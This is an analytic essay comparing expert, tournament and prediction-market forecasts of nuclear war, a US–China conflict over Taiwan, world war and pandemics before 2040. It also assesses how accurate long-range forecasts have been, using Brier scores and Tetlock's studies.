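Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that losses can spread quickly between the large cloud companies and AI developers, because the cloud companies invest in the developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. She adds that the cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years, and that foreigners own many of the assets at risk. She does not estimate the effect on output. Borrowing made the 2008 crisis much worse than the collapse of internet shares in 2000, so the growth in AI debt is a better reason for concern than the level of share prices.

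AI investment could collapse even while the technology was still improving. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that investment could fall even if AI delivers its productivity gains, because competition between AI companies might keep their profits low.

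## Forecasts from experts, tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasters can use current information that is mostly missing from historical counts, such as how many landing ships China has built or which arms treaties have expired. Several groups have published probabilities for wars, nuclear attacks and pandemics. These forecasts have end dates from 2030 to 2100, so we have to convert them to a common period before comparing them with the counts or with each other.

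The conversions below assume a constant yearly rate from the date of each forecast to its end date. This assumption works badly when a forecaster expects most of the danger in a few particular years, as many do with Taiwan. It also tends to understate the risk before 2040 in forecasts that cover many decades.

### Ten million nuclear deaths by 2045

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey so far of experts on nuclear risk, for the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. In the results, published in October 2024, the median expert gave 5%, the median superforecaster gave 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%.

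Scaled to the 13 years to 2040, the experts' 5% is about 3% and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.6%. The rough historical estimate for full-scale nuclear war was 0.7–7%, so the experts' figure is well inside that range and the superforecasters' figure is just below it.

Participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The last column below multiplies the chance of each event by its effect to give the share of the total risk in futures where the event happens.

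| Event | Experts' median chance | Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | Doubles | 50% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | Rises by half | 38% |
| Russia and NATO fight | 5% | Triples | 15% |

An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would raise the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe from 5% to 10%. If the chance of an invasion is 25%, the futures with an invasion account for 2.5 percentage points, half of the original risk. Without an invasion, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 3.3%. The shares for different events are only a rough guide to what the experts were worried about, because they overlap when more than one event could happen and the medians may come from different people.

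Several events, including a North Korean nuclear test and an accidental detonation, left the median forecast unchanged. Participants who divided the risk among five pairs of adversaries gave Russia and NATO the largest share, but the shares for the other four pairs were not much smaller. Settling any one of these conflicts would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

Participants with high forecasts tended to mention wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed that deterrence has worked for a long time, that safety mechanisms have improved and that most leaders will act rationally. These reasons don't explain the fivefold gap between the two groups very well, since all participants presumably knew about both the wars and the long record of deterrence.

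In one of the conditional questions, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a conflict between Russia and NATO, and experts gave 5%. If such a conflict tripled both groups' estimates of the risk of a nuclear war that kills millions, the experts' estimate would rise from 5% to 15% and the superforecasters' from 1% to 3%, still a fivefold difference. Much of the gap must therefore come from different views of how likely a war is to turn nuclear and then kill millions.

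Selection may also widen the gap between experts and superforecasters. People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or so, where assuming that little will change is usually right. We can't infer from these effects which group is closer to the truth.

New safeguards could lower the risk before 2040, though the experts expected few. They most favoured a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by a quarter but gave governments only a 15% chance of setting it up. Allowing for that chance lowers a 5% forecast to only about 4.8%.

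Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where four of the five conflicts in the survey would probably begin.

Earlier surveys listed by Williams and colleagues show how much estimates depend on the question's wording and date. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 (equivalent to 8% over 13 years). In 2005, 79 security experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years (25% over 13 years). In 2015, 50 national security experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years (3% over 13 years). The 2015 estimate is close to the 2024 experts' estimate, although it refers to a much larger war.

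### How far apart experts are on escalation

A median forecast can hide disagreement within a group. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton measured how much experts disagree about the steps from a small clash to a nuclear war. They held three workshops in 2024, on American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each had 12 to 14 participants, including forecasters, nuclear policy experts and country specialists.

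Participants read four imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that each crisis would pass each of six thresholds, from 100 further deaths, through a nuclear alert and the first use of a nuclear weapon, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add paths that skipped a threshold. They discussed each step together but kept their estimates private, so that nobody would simply shift towards the most confident participant's view.

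Kwong and colleagues describe the resulting uncertainty as extraordinary. Participants disagreed about which path to nuclear war was most likely and how much the original crisis mattered. They disagreed somewhat less about whether leaders could control a war after the first nuclear use. Some expected an adversary to put its nuclear forces on alert before the first 100 further deaths, while others expected it to wait until after them.

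Such disagreements become much larger when forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps. If one expert gives each of six steps a 60% chance and another gives each a 30% chance, they differ by a factor of two on every step but by a factor of 64 on the chance that all six happen (4.7% versus 0.07%).

Forecasts varied even more in an earlier exercise. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Kwong and colleagues report that the highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

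The workshops counted any nuclear detonation outside a country's own territory, including a test over the sea, as nuclear use. Participants thought that a test or demonstration was the most probable form of first use and that the United States was unlikely to respond to one with a nuclear weapon. A high forecast under this definition doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects an attack on a city, because it also covers some detonations that would kill nobody.

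### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, read each other's arguments and tried to persuade each other before giving final forecasts.

The median superforecaster put the chance of nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.5% by 2030 and 1.8% by 2050. The 13 nuclear experts gave 1% and 3.4%. At the rates implied for each period, the chance before 2040 is 0.8% for the superforecasters and 1.6% for the experts.

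These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the survey's threshold of 10 million, so the tournament's event should be much less likely. But the superforecasters' converted forecasts are 0.8% for the tournament's event and 0.6% for the survey's. The two groups weren't identical and answered two years apart, which may explain the inconsistency. A gap of less than a factor of two between such medians is therefore probably not worth explaining.

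Another question was about a single nuclear attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The 37 superforecasters who answered gave a 1.5% chance by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030. Only four nuclear experts answered, and they gave 2% and 4.5%. In both groups, the implied rate falls from 0.7–0.9% a year through 2024 to about 0.4% a year afterwards, probably because some forecasters considered the first year of the war in Ukraine unusually dangerous. If the rate stayed at 0.4% a year, the chance before 2040 would be about 5%.

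The teams disagreed about the base rate of nuclear catastrophe. The most common answer was zero, but some forecasters counted hostile uses of any size and got one or two in 77 years. One team said the choice of what to count could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of years without an event. After 77 years, this gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year, not a best estimate.

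They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. Some believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. This disagreement affects estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies much more than estimates of the chance of 10 million deaths, because a few dozen bombs on large cities could kill that many people directly.

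### Pandemics, natural and engineered

For pandemics, the tournament again set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger's essay on the danger of a war over Taiwan, gives the median forecasts of such a pandemic by 2100 as 1.8% and 3.8%. It attributes the higher figure to the superforecasters, probably by mistake, since they gave lower chances of catastrophe than the experts across the tournament as a whole. The two medians convert to 0.3% and 0.6% before 2040.

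Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity over three to five years gives a similar result, a 0.4–0.6% chance before 2040 with the corrected figures. This agreement is weak evidence, because the curve excludes engineered diseases and the extension goes well beyond the 1918 influenza, which killed less than 2% of humanity. The tournament's medians also don't help estimate the chance of another pandemic like COVID-19, for which the historical estimate was 10–25%.

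In 2025 the institute published a separate study of how AI could affect biological risk. The median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

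Over 13 years, those rates give 4%, 18% and 5%. The 18% may be the most relevant, because tests that year suggested AI had already reached the virologists' level, years earlier than most experts expected. How much such skill helps someone in a real laboratory is a separate question. The 18% can't be used as the chance of an engineered COVID-19, because an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be far smaller than a severe pandemic, which would have to kill more than 2 million people a year.

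### War between the United States and China

Anyone can submit a probability on Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines the submissions into a community forecast. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (TomL, 2021) stood at 15% in mid-November 2025, with 575 forecasters. A similar question about a war before 2050 also stood at 15%, but with only 60 forecasters.

If both questions define war the same way, the chance of war before 2050 should be higher than the chance before 2035, unless the risk disappears at the end of 2034. A stricter definition for 2050 could explain the equal numbers, but only if it excluded a large share of the wars that count for 2035. The simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions and few of them checked one forecast against the other.

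Because the two questions contradict each other, the estimated chance of war before 2040 depends heavily on which one is used. The 2035 question implies a risk of 1.8% a year and a 21% chance of war before 2040. The 2050 question implies 0.7% a year and an 8% chance. Taking both at face value means assuming a risk of 1.8% a year until the end of 2034 and none afterwards, which gives a 13% chance. The 2035 question deserves more weight because it had almost ten times as many forecasters, but extending its rate to 2040 assumes that the late 2030s will be as dangerous as the next few years.

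The Metaculus forecast has also moved a lot. Beck quotes 22% in an essay written soon after the question opened. By December 2024 it had fallen to 9%, with 433 forecasters, and eleven months later it had risen to 15%. Converted to a 13-year period, the three forecasts are 22%, 11% and 21%.

Forecasts from smaller groups can differ more from the main forecast. *US-China war before 2035?* (will_aldred, 2024) splits the same question by whether the United States says it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. In November 2025, its 22 forecasters gave a 5% chance of war in either case, which implies 5% overall, compared with 15% on the main question.

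Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic* (2021) uses a lower threshold, a conflict that kills at least 100 people before 2050. In autumn 2025 its 87 forecasters gave this a 49% chance, about three times the chance other Metaculus forecasters gave a war. Together, the two forecasts imply that roughly two in three such clashes would stop short of war.

In November 2025, the 28 forecasters on a Metaculus question gave a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict involving the United States, China or Taiwan before 2035, or about 2% before 2040. That is a tenth of the chance of a US–China war, so they seem to expect about one such war in ten to turn nuclear.

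Forecasters thought a US war with Russia was less likely. In October 2025, the 406 forecasters answering *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (AlyssaStevens, 2021) together put the chance at 10%, which is equivalent to about 6% before 2040 if the risk is the same each year.

Some forecasts can't be converted into probabilities. The Chinese international relations scholar Yan Xuetong expects intense but managed competition and a lower risk of direct war by 2035, according to Yan's own summary, *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026). This adds a view from Beijing, which the American and European surveys mostly lack, but "lower" could mean a fall from 20% to 15% or from 5% to 1%.

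### An invasion of Taiwan

Most forecasts of a US–China war depend on Taiwan. McGuire and Ottinger's essay cites about 800 forecasters who gave China a 37% chance of invading Taiwan within ten years. McGuire, who made the essay's own forecasts, gives 25%. One reason to take these numbers seriously is that China is building landing barges and stockpiling minerals that sanctions might cut off. Xi Jinping has also reportedly ordered the military to be ready by 2027. But China could prepare for an invasion without having decided to launch one, and this evidence doesn't show very well whether it plans to invade or only to threaten Taiwan.

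Forecasts for different periods imply very different yearly rates.

| Forecast | Chance | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025: invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Forecasters quoted by McGuire and Ottinger: invasion within ten years | 37% | 4.5% |
| Manifold, May 2026: full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10% |

The first of these, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, covers the widest range of attacks but implies the lowest rate. A low rate makes sense for a six-month forecast, because China could hardly prepare an invasion unnoticed, and forecasters who see no preparations can nearly rule one out. But it is weak evidence about the risk in the 2030s. The last, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, is a play-money market. If its implied rate held until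 2040, the chance of an invasion would be 75%. Hardly any forecaster would accept that, so the bettors must think the danger is concentrated in the next few years.

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would start a great-power war only if another great power fought China. Metaculus forecasters gave a 62% chance that the United States would intervene, according to McGuire and Ottinger. Earlier, in October 2024, 1,260 forecasters gave a 65% chance on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022). McGuire prefers 50%, because the Trump administration seems less willing to fight for other countries, but thinks China might force the decision by attacking American bases first.

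Multiplying 37% by 62% gives a 23% chance that the two countries fight over Taiwan within ten years. This is higher than the 15% forecast for a US–China war before 2035, even though that forecast covers wars over any issue. The difference may arise because some American interventions would be too small to count as a war. If not, at least one of these forecasts is wrong.

McGuire multiplies 37% by 50% and then by a 5% chance that the war turns nuclear, which gives 0.9% within ten years. The 5% is a personal judgement based partly on past wars that nuclear powers lost or nearly lost without using nuclear weapons, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and partly on the ways an accident could happen. For example, American missiles aimed at Chinese anti-ship weapons might also destroy nuclear weapons stored nearby, and China might mistake this for the start of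 a nuclear attack.

An invasion of Taiwan could delay AI even if the United States stayed out and no great-power war followed, because Taiwan does about 70% of advanced chip manufacturing, by McGuire and Ottinger's estimate. A count of great-power wars would not include such an invasion.

### World war

Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22% on 6 September 2026, down from 25% in June, with about 3,300 forecasters. Under the definition quoted in Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, the war has to kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with at least 30% of the world's output or half of its population. A country counts as involved if at least 1,000 of its people die in combat or it kills at least 1,000.

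The 22% forecast for 2050 corresponds to 13% before 2040. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) shows that the same forecast was also 22% in April 2022. More than four years have since passed without a world war, so the unchanged forecast means the implied yearly risk has risen from about 0.9% to 1.1%.

The 22% figure seems too high next to Metaculus' other forecasts. The chances of a US–China war and a US–Russia war before 2050 add up to at most 25%. Unless wars between other countries added a lot to the risk, nearly nine in ten of those wars would have to kill 10 million people to reach 22%. Of the ten great-power wars since 1816, only the two world wars were that deadly.

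The nuclear survey also suggests that the 22% is too high. At the rate it implies, the chance of a world war before 2045 is about 18%, while the experts gave a 5% chance of 10 million nuclear deaths in that time. For both figures to be right, the other 13 percentage points would have to come from wars that killed 10 million people almost entirely with conventional weapons, even though the countries fighting them would probably have nuclear ones. A famous question also attracts many casual forecasters, and in the nuclear survey members of the public gave higher chances than either the experts or the superforecasters.

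### Why the UN survey gives no probability

In September 2026 the United Nations published its second *Global Risk Report*, based on a survey of 1,300 people from government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations in 155 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within a year, and 76% within seven years.

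The 36% figure is the share of respondents who expected a major war by 2027, not an estimate of its probability. If every respondent's estimate of that probability rose from 30% to 60%, the share expecting a war could rise from zero to 100%.

Treating the shares as probabilities also gives absurd results. The 36% would imply a 99.7% chance of a large-scale war before 2040, and the 76% would imply 93%.

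The wording is also a problem because it covers the effects of wars that have already begun, such as the one in the Middle East. A respondent could expect such effects to spread within a year without expecting any great powers to fight each other.

Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that war has also risen 16 places since 2024 in the ranking of how soon each risk might arrive, the largest rise among the 28 risks. But a risk can rise in a ranking simply because others fall. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places and biological risks fell 8. Biological risks also dropped out of the ten most important risks in every region, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN article. The chance of a pandemic probably didn't fall much in two years. It seems more likely that people were thinking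 less about COVID-19.

The share of respondents who appear to expect war can depend heavily on the question asked. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), only 14% of respondents chose armed conflict between or within states as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. They could choose only one of 33 risks, and 18% chose economic confrontation. The 14% therefore excludes anyone who thought war was very likely but economic confrontation slightly more likely.

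The same difference appears in surveys of Americans. Williams and colleagues cite polls in which the share who thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. When they asked a sample of Americans for a probability instead, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 10%.

These surveys can still show that officials and the public are more worried about war than they used to be, and some respondents may know things that forecasters don't. But there is no way to turn their answers into a yearly rate.

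### The forecasts beside the historical rates

| Event | Forecast | Converted to before 2040 | From historical counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war | Metaculus, 15% before 2035 | 21% | 3–17% for any great-power war, or 23% at a constant 2% a year |
| US–China war | Metaculus, 15% before 2050 | 8% | As above |
| US–Russia war | Metaculus, 10% before 2050 | 6% | As above |
| World war with 10 million deaths | Metaculus, 22% before 2050 | 13% | About 1–7% |
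| Nuclear attack with more than 1,000 deaths | 2022 tournament, 4–4.5% by 2030 | 5% | 7–14% for any nuclear use |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Experts, 5% before 2045 | 3% | 0.7–7% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters, 1% before 2045 | 0.6% | As above |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | 2022 tournament, 1.8–3.8% by 2100 | 0.3–0.6% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Experts, 0.3% or 1.5% a year | 4% or 18% | 7% or 20% for a severe accidental pandemic, depending on the origin of COVID-19 |

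The 1–7% estimate for a world war combines two methods. The lower part of that range is based on the assumption that a fifth of great-power wars become as deadly as a world war, and the 7% is Clauset's estimate for a war as large as the Second World War. None of the forecasts covers a global depression, for which the historical estimate was 8–11%.

The most important gap is in the first row, where Metaculus' 2035 question implies a higher chance of war between one pair of countries than most of the historical estimates give for all great powers together. Combining it with the US–Russia forecast gives about 25%, if the two are independent, which is more than even a constant 2% a year would give.

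Part of the explanation is that forecasters can see two great powers preparing to fight over Taiwan. The lowest historical estimates depend on the assumption that great-power war became much rarer after 1945, and this dispute is a good reason to doubt that the risk is as low as 3%. The other part is the conversion, since 21% is right only if the danger continues at the same rate after 2034. The 13% that fits both Metaculus questions is a more cautious estimate and is within the historical range.

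For nuclear use, the forecasts are lower than the count-based estimates. The gap mostly reflects the choice of prior, since the lower count-based estimate, 7%, is close to the tournament's 5%. The tournament question also covered only nuclear use that killed more than 1,000 people, which excludes a demonstration detonation over the sea or a strike on a remote military target.

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe differ fivefold, but both are so low that the record since 1945 gives little basis for choosing between them. For the period before 2040, the two groups' estimates differ by less than 3 percentage points, while the two Metaculus questions on a US–China war give chances that differ by 13.

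## How accurate long-range forecasts of such events have been

Most old long-range forecasts are hard to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past attempts to predict events at least ten years ahead and learned little from them, because forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely and rarely said how confident they were.

A forecast with a probability and a deadline is easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

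For example, in October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months. Russia did not, so the forecast scores 0.16², or 0.026. If Russia had, it would have scored (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71. In November, just after Russia withdrew from Kherson, the company Good Judgment gave a 5% chance for the following 12 months. That forecast scores 0.0025, and would have scored 0.90 if Russia had used a nuclear weapon.

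### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on long-range forecasts of world politics comes from a small side project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. Each question covered the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares the forecasts of specialists in each subject with those of well-educated generalists.

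| Subject | Years ahead | How often it happened | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Score for always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secessions | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders and secessions | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
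| Borders and secessions | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse with time partly because more of the events have happened by then, so the last column is the fairer comparison. It is also a demanding one, because nobody could have known those base rates in advance. At 25 years, the specialists' error on nuclear weapons was about half that of the base-rate forecast. On borders, both groups' error was only about an eighth smaller than that of the base-rate forecast.

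The nuclear specialists were good at distinguishing countries that would become nuclear powers from those that would not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, lists the average 25-year forecasts. Specialists gave Pakistan 71%, North Korea 72% and India 75%, while generalists gave each a little over 50%. Specialists also gave lower chances than generalists to most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Their largest error was giving 52% to Iran, which also stayed non-nuclear.

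Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about border changes. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast suggests that building a bomb is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key facts, whereas outsiders can follow a border dispute fairly well. Treisman argues that expertise is most useful where causes are regular but not obvious. Countries need much the same things to build a bomb, but borders change for many different reasons. Great-power wars seem more like border changes in this respect, so the specialists' success with nuclear weapons is weak support for trusting expert forecasts of war.

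The result also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and two of the three count twice because both surveys asked about them. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

The answer scale is an even bigger problem for rare disasters. Participants could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who put the chance of an event at 1% and someone who put it at 4% would both have answered 0%. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell such chances apart, which most forecasts of nuclear catastrophe require.

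### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the organisers checked the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The resolved questions concerned events only about two or three years ahead.

Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

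Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The organisers looked at AI results on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

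Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The organisers attribute this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

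The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by the end of 2024, and its experts gave 2%. Those forecasts score well, at 0.0002 and 0.0004, but always predicting no change would have scored a perfect zero.

### Forecasts about Ukraine and Taiwan

In late 2022 and May 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected published forecasts of nuclear use and of a conflict over Taiwan. The table shows scores for eleven whose deadlines have passed. None of the events happened. China practised a blockade of Taiwan in 2024 but did not impose one.

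| Forecast | Event | Chance given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, October 2022 | Russian nuclear detonation by the end of 2022 | 6% | 0.004 |
| Hypermind, October 2022 | Hostile nuclear detonation within two months | 11% | 0.012 |
| Swift Centre, October 2022 | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe within six months | 9% | 0.008 |
| Samotsvety, October 2022 | Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within a year | 16% | 0.026 |
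| Good Judgment, November 2022 | Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within a year | 5% | 0.003 |
| Polymarket, May 2023 | Russian nuclear detonation by the end of June 2023 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Hypermind, May 2023 | Nuclear weapon used to kill in 2023 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Insight Prediction, November 2022 | Armed conflict between China and Taiwan by 2023 | 6% | 0.004 |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2025 | 5% | 0.003 |
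| Metaculus, May 2023 | Chinese blockade of Taiwan by 2025 | 11% | 0.012 |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths by 2026 | 23% | 0.053 |

Some forecasts of such events can't be scored. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a 17% chance of "imminent" global nuclear war but set no deadline. Good Judgment gave a 17% chance of claims that China or Taiwan had used weapons against the other in 2023, and whether that happened depends on which claims count.

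The average score for the eleven is 0.012. That is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but slightly worse than the 0.010 for always answering 10%.

The results also don't show that these forecasters were too alarmist. Their probabilities add up to 1.02, so they expected about one of the eleven events to happen. If every probability was right and the events were independent, there was still a 34% chance that none would happen. But the questions overlap heavily. Five of the seven nuclear questions cover part of the same few months after September 2022, so the eleven questions are closer to two or three separate tests.

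In an older, longer-range forecast on the list, six superforecasters in July 2021 gave a median 14% chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. No such conflict had occurred when the period ended in July 2026. Their squared-error score of 0.020 is better than the 0.053 for Metaculus, which gave a similar event a 23% chance over a shorter period, but their forecast made the absence of such a conflict only 1.1 times as likely as Metaculus's did (0.86/0.77).

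### Fifty-six questions to tell 1% from 5%

There is hardly any reason to trust Good Judgment's 5% forecast more than Samotsvety's 16%, even though it scored ten times better. Good Judgment put the chance that nothing would happen at 95% and Samotsvety put it at 84%, so when nothing happened, the evidence favoured Good Judgment by only 0.95/0.84, or 1.13 to 1.

The evidence is weaker still when both forecasts are low. Suppose one forecaster gives every question a 1% chance and another gives 5%. Each time nothing happens, the odds in favour of the first forecaster rise by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.042. For the evidence to reach ten to one after n uneventful questions,

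(0.99/0.95)^n = 10

which gives n = 56. The questions have to be independent, so several forecasts about the same crisis count roughly as one.

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 at 1%, and nuclear experts put it at 5%. If 2045 arrives without one, a reader who started with equal confidence in the two groups should be 51% confident in the superforecasters. Reaching ten-to-one odds in their favor this way would take 56 such periods without a catastrophe, or well over a thousand years.

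A single disaster would be much more informative than an uneventful question. It would favour the 5% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by five to one, enough to cancel 39 uneventful questions. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%, so when AI reached that level, the result favoured the experts by 3.7 to 1. That is about as much evidence as 32 uneventful questions would provide between the 1% and 5% forecasters.

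Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes by the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01% both get Brier scores close to 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The larger penalty discourages forecasters from rounding small risks down to zero, but logarithmic scoring doesn't make a record with no catastrophes any more informative.

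Conditional forecasts can't be scored if the condition is never met, as with the 50% estimate for Kherson. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Poast considers this forecast quite accurate because NATO survived and Western Europe stayed at peace, but that seems too generous, since the prediction was never tested.

### Does skill over one year last for fifteen?

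Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next year or so, because forecasts of rare catastrophes take too long to check. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this slow feedback as a basic problem for forecasting tournaments.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts over long horizons. When a country that went nuclear was paired at random with one that didn't, nuclear specialists had given the first a higher chance of doing so 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. For generalists the figure fell from 93% to 89%, so the specialists' lead grew with time. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving no weight to a good record means being certain that something has made it worthless, which is hard to justify.

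Forecasters' short-term accuracy may not help readers choose between their long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100.

AI forecasters that do better at short range can do worse at long range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a test in which 28 language models predicted quantities such as population and territory in a simulated world. More capable models tended to do better at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) and worse at the longest (−0.42). The second correlation is uncertain, with a 95% range from −0.72 to −0.02, and human forecasters may not show the same pattern.

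Sceptics say good long-range forecasts mostly restate the base rate. Tetlock's 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and their answers fit this view surprisingly well. The estimates in the last column are based only on the absence of nuclear use from 1945 to 1997, with the a = 1/2 prior.

| Years from 1997 | Proliferation specialists' average | Generalists' average | From the zero count |
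|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% | 42% |

Specialists and generalists disagreed about the first ten years, but hardly at all about the next fifty or hundred. The close match with the zero count is partly luck, because setting a = 1 would give 49% and 66% for the two longest periods. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points among specialists on the 50-year question.

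Current knowledge can improve a forecast to 2040 because the forecast covers the next few years as well as the distant ones. Suppose an event's long-run risk is 1% a year, and a forecaster correctly sees that it is now 4%, with the extra risk halving every two years. The chance of the event over the next year is then 3.5%, rather than the 1% implied by the long-run rate. Over 13 years it is 19% rather than 12%, but over the last five of those years alone it is 5.3% rather than 4.9%.

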